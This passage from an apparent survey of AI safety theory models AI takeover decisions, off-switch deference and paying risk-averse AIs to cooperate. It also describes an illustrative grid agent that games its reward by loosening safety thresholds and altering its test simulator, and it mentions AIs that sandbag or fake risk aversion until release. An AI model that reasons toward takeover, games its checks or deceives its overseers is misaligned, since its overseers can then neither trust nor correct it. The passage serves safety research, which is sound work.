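The prospect of a stronger AI also gives humans a reason to strike early. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. Suppose a war destroys 20% of all resources, the winner takes the rest, and humans would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 in ten years. War today gives humans 0.8 × 80% = 64% of present resources on average. In ten years, the AI could expect 0.7 × 80% = 56% from a war, so it would accept no less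 in peace, and humans would keep at most 44%. Humans therefore do better by attacking now, even though the AI has done nothing to provoke them.

A promise by the AI to take less in future would remove the motive, but nobody could enforce it. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides richer. In this example, humans would do better by waiting only if total resources grew by more than about 45%. So whether trade prevents a pre-emptive war depends on how fast the economy grows compared with the AI's power.

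### An AI that wants what the human wants

An AI that has the same goal as the human has no motive to strike first. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, a robot that shares the human's goal but is unsure what the human wants gains by leaving its off switch alone. The size of the gain depends on how unsure the robot is.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −40 and 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids a 40% chance of a booking worth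 −20 on average.

If Rob is more confident, and thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, asking is still slightly better than booking at once (40.5 against 40). If Alice has the same probability e of answering wrongly whatever the hotel is worth to her, asking is worth 18 − 26e in the first case and 40.5 − 41e in the second.

| Rob's estimate of the hotel's value | Booking at once | Asking Alice | Error rate at which asking stops being better |
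|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The gain from asking disappears once Rob is certain. Even before that, the more confident Rob books without asking if asking would take up more than 0.5 units' worth of Alice's time. The incentive to leave the switch alone therefore shrinks as an AI learns what people want.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who lets a plan worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she lets through a plan worth −2 about 45% of the time, but a plan worth −20 only about 12% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to other patterns of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that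 a robot facing a human of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

Developers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that excessive uncertainty made the robot less useful, and that its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the human's decision was the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore concludes that an AI's deference depends on both how well calibrated its uncertainty is and where else it can get information.

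Neth adds that some AIs might not value information at all. An expected-utility maximiser never expects free information to make its decision worse if it is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. But revising beliefs exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated AI would know that it might make mistakes. An AI that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes might also refuse to ask for information because the answer could mislead it.

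Other researchers want to drop some of the axioms of expected utility to make AI safer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for agents that cannot compare every pair of options, which violates completeness, and for utilities in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, which violates continuity. A designer might use such utilities to rank accepting shutdown above any amount of ordinary reward.

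Even an AI with exactly the right goal may have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human if it knows something she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant with code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0.

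If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so both the user and the assistant do better when the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

Telling the user everything the assistant knows would solve this, because she could then make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the AI defer less often. This makes it harder for a government to decide whether to pre-empt, because an AI that bypasses its overseers for their own good may look the same to it as one preparing a takeover.

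## A risky takeover compared with an offer of payment

A government deciding whether to pre-empt an AI needs to know how much the AI stands to gain by fighting. As Shulman pointed out, an AI with a lower chance of winning has less reason to fight. A weaker AI is therefore safer, because it is less likely to attempt a takeover and less likely to succeed if it tries.

Suppose an AI's takeover attempt would succeed with probability q. Success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0, and the value it places on peace is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The AI attempts a takeover if q is greater than the value of peace, which has probability q, so the overall chance of a successful takeover is q². This is 81% at q = 0.9, 25% at q = 0.5 and 1% at q = 0.1. Failed attempts, which could also do great damage, are most common at q = 0.5, where they happen 25% of the time.

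If peace is worth nothing to the AI, it has a reason to attempt a takeover whenever q, its probability of success, is above zero, and only a low q protects people. This is why Shulman wanted AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources.

### Five factors in the AI's decision

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* divides an AI's incentives into five factors, which correspond closely to the terms of the takeover condition.

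| Factor | What it measures | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How much the AI values its best peaceful option | A |
| Ambition | How much it values the world it would control after a success | S |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way | part of C |
| Success probability | Its own estimate of the chance that the attempt works | q |
| Aversion to failure | How much it dislikes the results of a failed attempt | a low F |

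Ambition depends on the kind of takeover that is possible. You might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if the only way to get it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needs allies with other goals should also expect a smaller share of the winnings. Inhibition resembles a moral rule, such as refusing to steal money from a bank however useful the money would be. A harm penalty and an aversion to lying are both kinds of inhibition.

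Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many ways. If an attempt is almost certain to work, aversion to failure hardly matters. If there are many routes to power, the AI can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. For example, an AI with a rule against lying might find a form of deception that its internal definition of lying doesn't cover. And if takeover requires almost no sacrifice, even very slight ambition is enough to motivate it.

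Without that premise, the AI has to weigh all five factors. Suppose someone wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip more thoroughly, but they would have to spend a month away from home. They would probably stay home and accept a little doubt about the paperclip. An AI with several goals could face a similar choice, unless it was so powerful that it could take over without giving up anything else it wanted.

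Inhibitions are also more useful when the AI has few routes to power. If it could win only by hacking data centres and lying to people, fairly crude training against hacking and lying might be enough to stop it. Carlsmith wrote in a reply to a critic that there was no very clean argument that such AIs would seek power in dangerous ways, only a list of difficulties that grow more worrying as takeover becomes easier. These weaker AIs matter because they might help people make later, stronger ones safe.

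One commenter on the post expected a misaligned AI to value peaceful options very little, because its goals would hardly overlap with ours and people could not credibly promise it a share of the future. The commenter also expected it to choose plans that looked harmless while shifting power towards itself. A could then be high only because peace was a good way to prepare for a later attack.

### Would an AI prefer compromise to an easy takeover?

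Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in the comments that an AI might decline even an easy takeover. It could sell its work, get rich legally and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War wastes resources, and both humans and other AIs would resist a conqueror. He added that takeover may become less attractive relative to compromise even as it becomes easier. This could happen if, for example, a stronger AI can also strike better bargains.

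An AI that values every unit of resources equally, and is certain of winning a takeover that would destroy 5% of everything, prefers peace only if it expects to own more than 95% of everything in peace. If peaceful trade would make the world economy three times the size it would have after a takeover, before counting the 5% loss, the AI needs only about 32% of that larger economy. Barnett is therefore right that an easy takeover need not be worthwhile, but to prefer peace the AI must expect either an enormous share of the world's resources or very large gains from trade.

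He also pointed out that people with different values rarely try to conquer one another, and that the rest of the world had not violently disempowered him. This is weak evidence about a powerful AI. Hardly anyone has a realistic chance of conquering the world, so people's restraint could be due to a low q as easily as a high A.

Another commenter replied that Barnett was really denying that takeover would be easy, because the risk and expense of war help make it hard. Barnett answered that an AI could find takeover easy and still calculate that taking over would leave it one paperclip worse off overall. The disagreement is partly about what "easy" means, and the takeover condition avoids it by treating q and C separately from A.

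The other reply was that lawful behaviour could still be disastrous. AIs might spread an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starved to feed a growing robot economy, or bribe politicians to legalise factories whose heat would boil the oceans. Barnett said he would count the second case as violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. The commenter answered that the AIs could lobby legally instead. Barnett conceded that his argument did not cover people voluntarily handing control to AIs over time. Humans may therefore lose control permanently even if a high A prevents a war.

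### Paying an AI to stay peaceful

If developers can influence what an AI wants, they may be able to make it accept a much smaller share of resources instead of attempting a takeover. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that companies train AIs to be risk-averse in resources so that people could afford to pay misaligned AIs to cooperate. At present, an AI that secretly wants paperclips has little to lose by rebelling, because people would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its goal.

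A risk-neutral AI values every unit of resources equally. If it has an even chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails, an attempt is worth half the universe to it. To dissuade it, people would have to offer more than half, even if the AI were certain of receiving the payment. If q is the probability that a takeover succeeds and h is the probability the AI assigns to receiving the payment, the offer must be more than q/h of the universe, which is 98% when q = 0.5 and h = 0.51. Forethought objects that such an offer would be ruinous, might leave the AI strong enough to take the rest, and would be very hard to believe.

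The proposal is to train the AI to behave roughly as if its utility from w dollars were

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where e is about 2.718 and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63, $1,000 is worth 0.99995, and the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1. The AI would take $40 for certain, worth 0.330, over an even chance of $100 or nothing, worth 0.316.

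The smallest sufficient offer follows in a few steps. Suppose a successful takeover brings resources so vast that their utility is effectively 1, and a failed one leaves the AI with nothing. An attempt is then worth q. An offer of x dollars is worth h(1 − e^(−αx)), because the AI receives it only with probability h. The AI cooperates if

h(1 − e^(−αx)) > q.

Dividing by h and rearranging gives e^(−αx) < 1 − q/h. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by −α, which reverses the inequality, gives

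x > −(1/α) ln(1 − q/h).

With α = 0.01, q = 0.5 and h = 0.51, the right-hand side is $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. The next table compares this AI with a risk-neutral one.

| q | h | Offer needed at α = 0.01 | Offer needed if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | $22 | 20% of the universe |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $81 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | $393 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.501 | $622 | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | $240 | 91% |
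| 0.9 | 0.9 | no deal | no deal |

There is no deal when q is at least h, meaning that the AI is at least as confident of winning as of being paid. No payment can raise the value of cooperation above h, so humans would have to offer the AI more than the takeover would bring. If q is even slightly below h, a modest sum is enough. The AI therefore behaves almost as if it were choosing the option most likely to give it a few hundred dollars.

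The $394 is the present value of all future payments, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money by 10% a year. At 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, that is 1.2 cents per million tokens, or about 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. Forethought suggests paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may deserve fair treatment. If the AI is aligned, it will probably spend the money on things people value anyway.

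### Why ordinary risk aversion is not enough

The small offer depends on a utility function with an upper limit. An AI whose utility is the square root of its resources is also risk-averse, but its utility has no limit. It cooperates in return for x if h√x is greater than q√W, where W is everything it would gain by taking over. The offer must then be more than (q/h)² of the universe, which is 96% at q = 0.5 and h = 0.51. Square-root utility reduces the required offer more when a takeover is unlikely to succeed. At q = 0.1 and h = 0.9, the AI would require about 1.2% of the universe, compared with 11% if its utility were linear, but even 1.2% would be an extraordinary payment.

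Forethought also recommends the exponential function because it gives the AI constant absolute risk aversion, meaning its existing wealth does not change how it ranks further gambles. The AI therefore won't become more willing to take risks as it saves its wages. Trainers can also check its choices without knowing how much money it thinks it has, or whether it counts money held by its copies as its own.

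An AI with this utility function would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe. Forethought concludes that this strange preference is stable on reflection. The AI satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so nobody can exploit it with the usual cycles of trades. Thinking about the long run wouldn't change its mind either, because if it refuses one gamble, it also refuses any number of independent repetitions of that gamble. The conclusion is less certain for a real AI, which could only approximate the formula.

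### How risk-averse should the AI be?

The offer is proportional to 1/α. At α = 0.000001, the same AI with q = 0.5 and h = 0.51 needs about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. It is almost risk-neutral about small sums, and would be nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001. Forethought thinks this wage could still be worth paying, since a superintelligence's work would be worth far more than $1,000 a day.

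Too high an α causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At α = 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft 0.09, so the AI cooperates. At α = 0.1, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 and theft about 0.63. The AI starts stealing once α rises above about 0.072. A higher α makes the AI less likely to seize the world but more likely to commit small thefts that are almost sure to succeed. Greater trust helps here as well, because if the AI were certain that people would pay, cooperation would be the better choice at any α.

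### What people could buy

A company could also pay an AI to work honestly. A misaligned AI may sandbag, or deliberately do poor work, on tasks that would make a takeover harder. Suppose that solving a safety research problem would reduce the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, and that the AI could keep its payment even if a takeover failed. A risk-neutral AI would then demand almost 2% of the universe for solving the problem, while an AI with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99. That payment would not stop the AI from attempting a takeover afterwards.

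Payment works less well when nobody can tell good research from bad. Forethought suggests auditing a sample of the work, having a different AI criticise it, or delaying payment until people can judge it. If the AI must wait five years and discounts future money by 10% a year, the $394 offer has to rise to about $633. The AI also has to believe that it is more likely to be paid for good work than to be paid for bad work or to take over.

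A company could get a misaligned AI to reveal its goal by offering it money to spend as it liked, subject to safety checks, and seeing what it bought. If the AI spent the money on paperclips, for example, researchers would learn its goal and could then use that AI to test methods for detecting and correcting misalignment. This requires an AI that values the money more than the chance of a takeover it gives up by revealing itself.

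### When no payment is enough

The largest gap in the proposal is the case of an AI so powerful that q is greater than h. Forethought replies that weaker AIs will probably come first, and that even a future superintelligence will be weaker at earlier stages of its training. At those stages, it might suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test or was being monitored. A deal could then secure its help with safety research before q rises too far. But q could rise quickly, and people might not notice when it passed h.

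Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such misjudgements are especially likely between humans and AIs, because people find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or interpret its workings. The two sides may also analyse the same information differently. Suppose h is 0.9 and people believe the AI puts its chance of winning, q, at 0.5. They offer it $82. If the AI instead puts q at 0.8, it needs $220 and attacks. Offering ten times as much would prevent this, since $820 is enough for any q up to about 0.8998. People can therefore protect themselves cheaply against misjudging q by overpaying, but no amount of money is enough once q is above h.

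The other remedy is to raise h. Goldstein also identifies commitment problems as a likely cause of war between AIs and humans. An AI has unusual reasons to doubt a promise, because developers control nearly everything it sees and may already have made it many false offers. It may also expect society to change so much that nobody honours old promises. Forethought recommends paying AIs regularly from the start, keeping certain channels free of false offers, and recording commitments in public documents that are hard to fake. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and governments could go further and give AIs the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein favour. Small payments also raise h, because the AI knows people can easily afford them.

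If each copy of an AI cares as much about payments to the other copies as about its own, one wage of 10 cents a day is enough for all of them. If each cares only about itself, every copy needs a wage. Forethought recommends paying them all. At the minimum rate of 10 cents each, a million copies would cost $100,000 a day, still far less than their work would be worth if they were capable enough to rebel.

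Outsiders could also try to hire the AI. If the AI gives its developer a 0.51 probability of paying a promised $394 and gives a rival a 0.5 probability of paying what it promises, the rival cannot hire it even by offering the universe. But if the AI trusted the rival more, say with probability 0.6, the rival would need to offer only about $180. Forethought expects developers to be more credible than outsiders, because developers can build a public record of paying and an outsider's offer might be a test.

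### Other ways a cautious AI could be dangerous

An AI could save its wages and spend them on a takeover. Forethought considers this a minor danger at 10 cents a day, particularly because AIs may already be running companies and advising governments. An AI this risk-averse would also be reluctant to invest, so its savings would grow slowly. The danger is greater at $1,000 a day, or if the company pays a thousand times the minimum as a precaution.

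Very risk-averse agents care a great deal about avoiding the worst outcomes, and a takeover might prevent a disaster. Forethought considers an AI with α = 0.01 that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. There is a 20% chance that somebody makes 2,000 red ones. A successful takeover would prevent this, so an attempt with q = 0.5 reduces the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it has a 51% chance of receiving $394, enough for 394 blue paperclips, which would offset some of the red ones. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8% chance of the worst outcome, in which there are red paperclips and no blue ones. This is below the 10% chance under a takeover attempt, so the AI cooperates.

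This answer assumes that the AI would still receive its wages during the disaster. If the disaster also ruined the company, the AI would face a 20% chance of the worst outcome if it cooperated and a 10% chance if it attempted a takeover. It would then attack, however high its wages were. A fund that kept paying the AI after the company failed might therefore do more to prevent an attack than higher wages would.

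The same aversion to disaster could make an AI refuse useful instructions. If it expects payment with probability h even in a catastrophe, it will accept an instruction that multiplies the risk of catastrophe by up to about 1/(1 − h). With h = 0.9, it tolerates a tenfold increase, but if the original risk was one in a billion, many worthwhile projects might raise it more than tenfold. Forethought warns developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising human welfare, because such an AI might drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of a worse fate. A safer goal would be to follow instructions within set limits.

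Cooperation may also be less predictable than it looks. An AI that spends $394 on paperclips slightly changes other people's lives, and over centuries those changes could greatly affect how many paperclips exist. Taking over would give the AI more control over the outcome. Forethought shows that a slightly larger payment would offset this advantage. If success would produce 1,000 paperclips, the required payment rises only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth of resources, however uncertain the long-run effects are.

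### Can training produce such an AI?

Companies could describe the desired attitude to risk in the documents that shape an AI's character, or train the AI on risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. Forethought also suggests adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. Its more ambitious methods use real money. In Resource Lottery Training, the AI chooses between options such as $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Trainers reward the choice with the higher expected utility under the target utility function. They then carry out the AI's choice and let it spend what it wins.

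An AI trained with points rather than real money could become cautious about points while remaining reckless about what it wants, such as paperclips. Money can buy progress towards almost any goal, so Forethought expects that an AI trained to be cautious about money would also become cautious about whatever it wanted to buy. Otherwise it would have to misunderstand what money could do or fail to act on its own goals, and either fault would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

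The second method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to ordinary reward-based training, sized so that each unit of reward raises the AI's utility from money by the same amount. Suppose α = 0.01, the AI starts with no money, and each unit of reward should add 0.1 to its utility. Ignoring discounting, the AI receives $10.54 for the first unit, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth, because each additional dollar adds less utility. A strategy that earns more reward on average therefore also gives the AI more expected utility from its payments.

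But an AI that ignored its wages and cared only about reward would do equally well in this training. The method therefore allows an AI with the desired preference to earn high reward, but does not ensure that the AI learns that preference. It also teaches nothing about risk when only two total rewards are possible, because any AI would then maximise its chance of the larger one. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

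The hardest part is getting risk aversion learned on small gambles to extend to a chance at world domination. Trainers could use prizes below $1,000 and then test the AI with prizes up to $100,000, but they cannot safely give it a real chance to take over. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models that learned risk aversion at low stakes kept much, but not all, of it at astronomically high stakes. It also cites an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on just 32 examples and found that it made risk-averse choices and described itself as risk-averse.

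An AI that already wants to take over might fake risk aversion until its developers release it. Forethought hopes to teach risk aversion before the AI understands its situation well enough to do this. It also points out that this training can succeed even if the AI learns the wrong goal. An AI that wants paperclips has failed to learn to follow instructions, but it would still accept a wage if it were sufficiently risk-averse. Training a model to write insecure code has made it malicious in unrelated conversations, so training for risk aversion might also have side effects, such as making the AI timid or unambitious. Forethought recommends experiments to find out.

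### An AI that is running out of resources

Even a risk-neutral AI may become cautious or reckless when its resources run low. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent with a budget that rises with each gain and falls with each loss. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops permanently. Its only goal is to maximise its total reward by a fixed deadline.

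The threat of having to stop gives an agent with a long future a reason to avoid risk, so that it can keep earning. But stopping also limits the agent's loss to its remaining budget, so it ignores any loss beyond that. This limit, which economists call limited liability, gives a nearly bankrupt agent a reason to gamble.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

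| Choice | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

When the patience budget is large, the assistant gives the moderate answer. When the budget is 10 and one round is left, it gives the extreme answer because it can lose only 10, however badly it offends the user. Making the −100 penalty ten times larger would not change this choice, but the user could change it by raising the reward for the neutral result of asking for more detail to above 9.

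The assistant stops preferring the risky option when enough rounds remain. To raise its budget from 10 to 20, it can ask for more detail ten times or give one extreme answer and accept a 5% chance of ending the conversation. Asking takes nine extra rounds, which at 7 units of reward per round would lose it about 63 units. The 5% risk would lose it, on average, about 0.35 units for every round still to come. By this rough calculation, asking is better when more than about 180 rounds remain. In a numerical comparison, Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the agent stopped choosing the risky action as the horizon rose from 100 rounds to 200.

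They also prove that an agent with a large enough budget ignores the risk of exhausting it and maximises average reward, and that the budget needed for this shrinks as the deadline approaches. Their model has only one resource, and the agent knows every probability exactly. Still, limited liability also applies to takeover. A fine adds nothing to C if the AI has nothing left to pay it with, and the threat of shutdown has little effect on an AI that expects to stop running tomorrow anyway.

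A daily wage therefore protects people less as an AI approaches retirement. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 has spent its past wages and is certain to receive 10 cents a day for 50 more days. The remaining $5 is worth about 0.049 to it, so it would attempt a takeover at any q above 4.9%, even though it is extremely risk-averse. A lump sum paid after retirement would give it something to lose until the end, if it trusted someone to spend the money on its goals after it stopped running.

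## Objectives that leave out harm, and penalties that put it back

An AI that accepts a wage instead of attempting a takeover does so because it expects to do better that way, and it still gives no weight to the people it might hurt. Developers could try to make harm to people count in the AI's utility function, either by subtracting a finite penalty for it or by making the AI put avoiding harm above everything else it wants. They might also leave harm out by mistake.

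### A power grid run on the wrong objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its developers reward it for keeping outages low and for passing regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so its code still passes the tests. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

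This agent faces no threat of shutdown and gains no resources. It creates the danger because its objective counts outages and test results but not the damage a blackout would do. In the takeover condition, harm would add nothing to C. The developers could forbid this trick once they noticed it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

In the formal model, a true reward function scores every outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as all the requests, data and logs the grid agent will ever receive. The designer cannot write the true reward down exactly, so the agent gets a proxy reward. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

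Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. A designer can use such an objective to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent is then free to use methods the designer would have forbidden. An AI trained to imitate human actions is less free to use such methods, but also has less chance to do things that people can't.

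### What counts as a catastrophe

In the model, catastrophe lies between two baselines. One is the contemporary value, the best average result available to an agent that chooses its policy with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. If the grid agent acted at random, it would struggle to get even one code change accepted, so the contemporary value is roughly the value of the grid as people run it today.

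The primordial value is the average true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where this value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

The threshold's position matters because if it were just below the contemporary value, a slightly less reliable grid would count as a catastrophe, even though nobody had lost control of anything. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, deals with this by measuring degrees of catastrophe. Its upper baseline is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Its lower baseline, the orthogonal value, is the value of a very simple course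 of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random at every moment.

Suppose the upper baseline is 0.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might reduce the result to 0.79, while an agent that reduced it to 0.2 would have undone three quarters of the benefits people had built. The worst possible outcome would be a poor reference point because a misaligned AI need not be malicious. Marklund and colleagues compare such an AI to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture.

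### How much information a safe proxy needs

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a minimum for how much a safe proxy must reveal about the true reward. It uses the idea of attainability, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, t the safety threshold, and b a baseline term equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's average performance is at least t, the proxy must contain at least D/a bits of information about the true reward, where

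D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ. It grows as b falls towards zero, because safe outcomes are then harder to find by chance.

The division by *a* reflects the need for a contingency plan. A designer could describe one safe outcome, but the agent might be unable to bring it about. It would then need a second safe outcome to aim for, and perhaps a third. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the agent must go through about a million on average before it finds one it can achieve.

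Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that specifying a safe proxy would take a prohibitive amount of information. They therefore expect that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective will tend to cause a catastrophe.

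### Putting numbers into the bound

The formula can give much smaller figures. In this reference's own calculations, with t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, D is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits, and dividing by a gives about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. A designer could in principle supply that much by answering 2.3 million well-chosen yes-or-no questions, which a large company could afford.

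| Baseline term b | Attainability a | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 29 million terabytes |

Making b extremely small changes D only modestly, because D depends on the logarithm of b. The bound reaches millions of terabytes only if even the most attainable outcome is extremely hard to bring about, or if safe outcomes are far rarer than in any row of the table.

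The estimate of terabytes per outcome is also misleading. D depends on how rare safe futures are, not on how much data it takes to write one out in full, which might be terabytes for the grid. If one future in a hundred were safe, a designer could pick a safe one from an agreed list with about 7 bits, however long each entry was. D is enormous only if safety depends on a very large number of separate things. If safety required a billion independent yes-or-no details to be right, the bound at an attainability of one in a million would be tens of terabytes.

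The theorem gives only a minimum. A safe proxy could require much more than 300 kilobytes, so these figures don't show that one is easy to write. But the strong conclusion needs either far more extreme values or a separate argument.

### Learning about one outcome from another

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was terrible could then infer nothing about a second blackout that began a minute later. The assumption makes the designer's task look much harder than it is, since people and machine-learning systems both generalise from examples.

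Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a now stands for the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this need not help. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

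That can happen when similar outcomes share an obstacle. If no spare transformer exists, the agent cannot bring about any future that needs one. But if a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them about 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

For the power grid, one obvious cell is the set of futures in which the grid runs much as it does now. People already bring about such a future most days, and a more capable agent should find it easier. If a group this broad can be treated as one cell, the theorem requires very little of the proxy. The argument for catastrophe then depends on whether the agent would generalise as people do in situations nobody has seen before, and the model does not specify this.

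### Why a less capable agent can be both safe and useful

Even a proxy that contains very little information can be useful if the agent does not pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start with an agent that chooses at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment. They then tilt its choice towards policies with a high expected proxy reward, so that each policy's chance of selection is proportional to e^(θ × expected proxy reward), where θ is the strength of the tilt.

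In an invented example, a grid agent can install any one of 1,000 updates. Of these, 500 are improvements with a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, and 499 do little, with a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. The remaining update loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator, and it has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 3.

| θ | Chance of the disastrous update | Average true reward |
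|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.01 |

With a little optimisation, the agent chooses more of the ordinary improvements, but with strong optimisation it finds the one update that exploits the proxy. The average true reward is highest near θ = 1, where the chance of disaster is already about ten times what it was at θ = 0. The theorem concerns only this average, so "safe" here can include a 1% chance of catastrophe.

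The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy and θ exist. Its proof uses a proxy made by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise, whereas the grid agent's proxy is systematically wrong. Developers would have to find the right θ by trial, and a mistake in one direction could be much worse than in the other.

Companies already limit optimisation by keeping a trained language model close to the model they started from, or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues hope for a method that gives up less capability. One candidate is to let the agent keep learning what people want while it works, since their bound applies only to a proxy fixed in advance. A grid agent that asked an engineer before changing the safety thresholds would need far less advance instruction about them.

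### A penalty for making people worse off

Another approach is to put harm into the objective explicitly. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. The harm in a given case is

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action),

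where the utility is that of the person affected. The expected harm of an action is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen. Cases in which the action made someone better off count as zero, so benefits to one patient cannot cancel harm to another.

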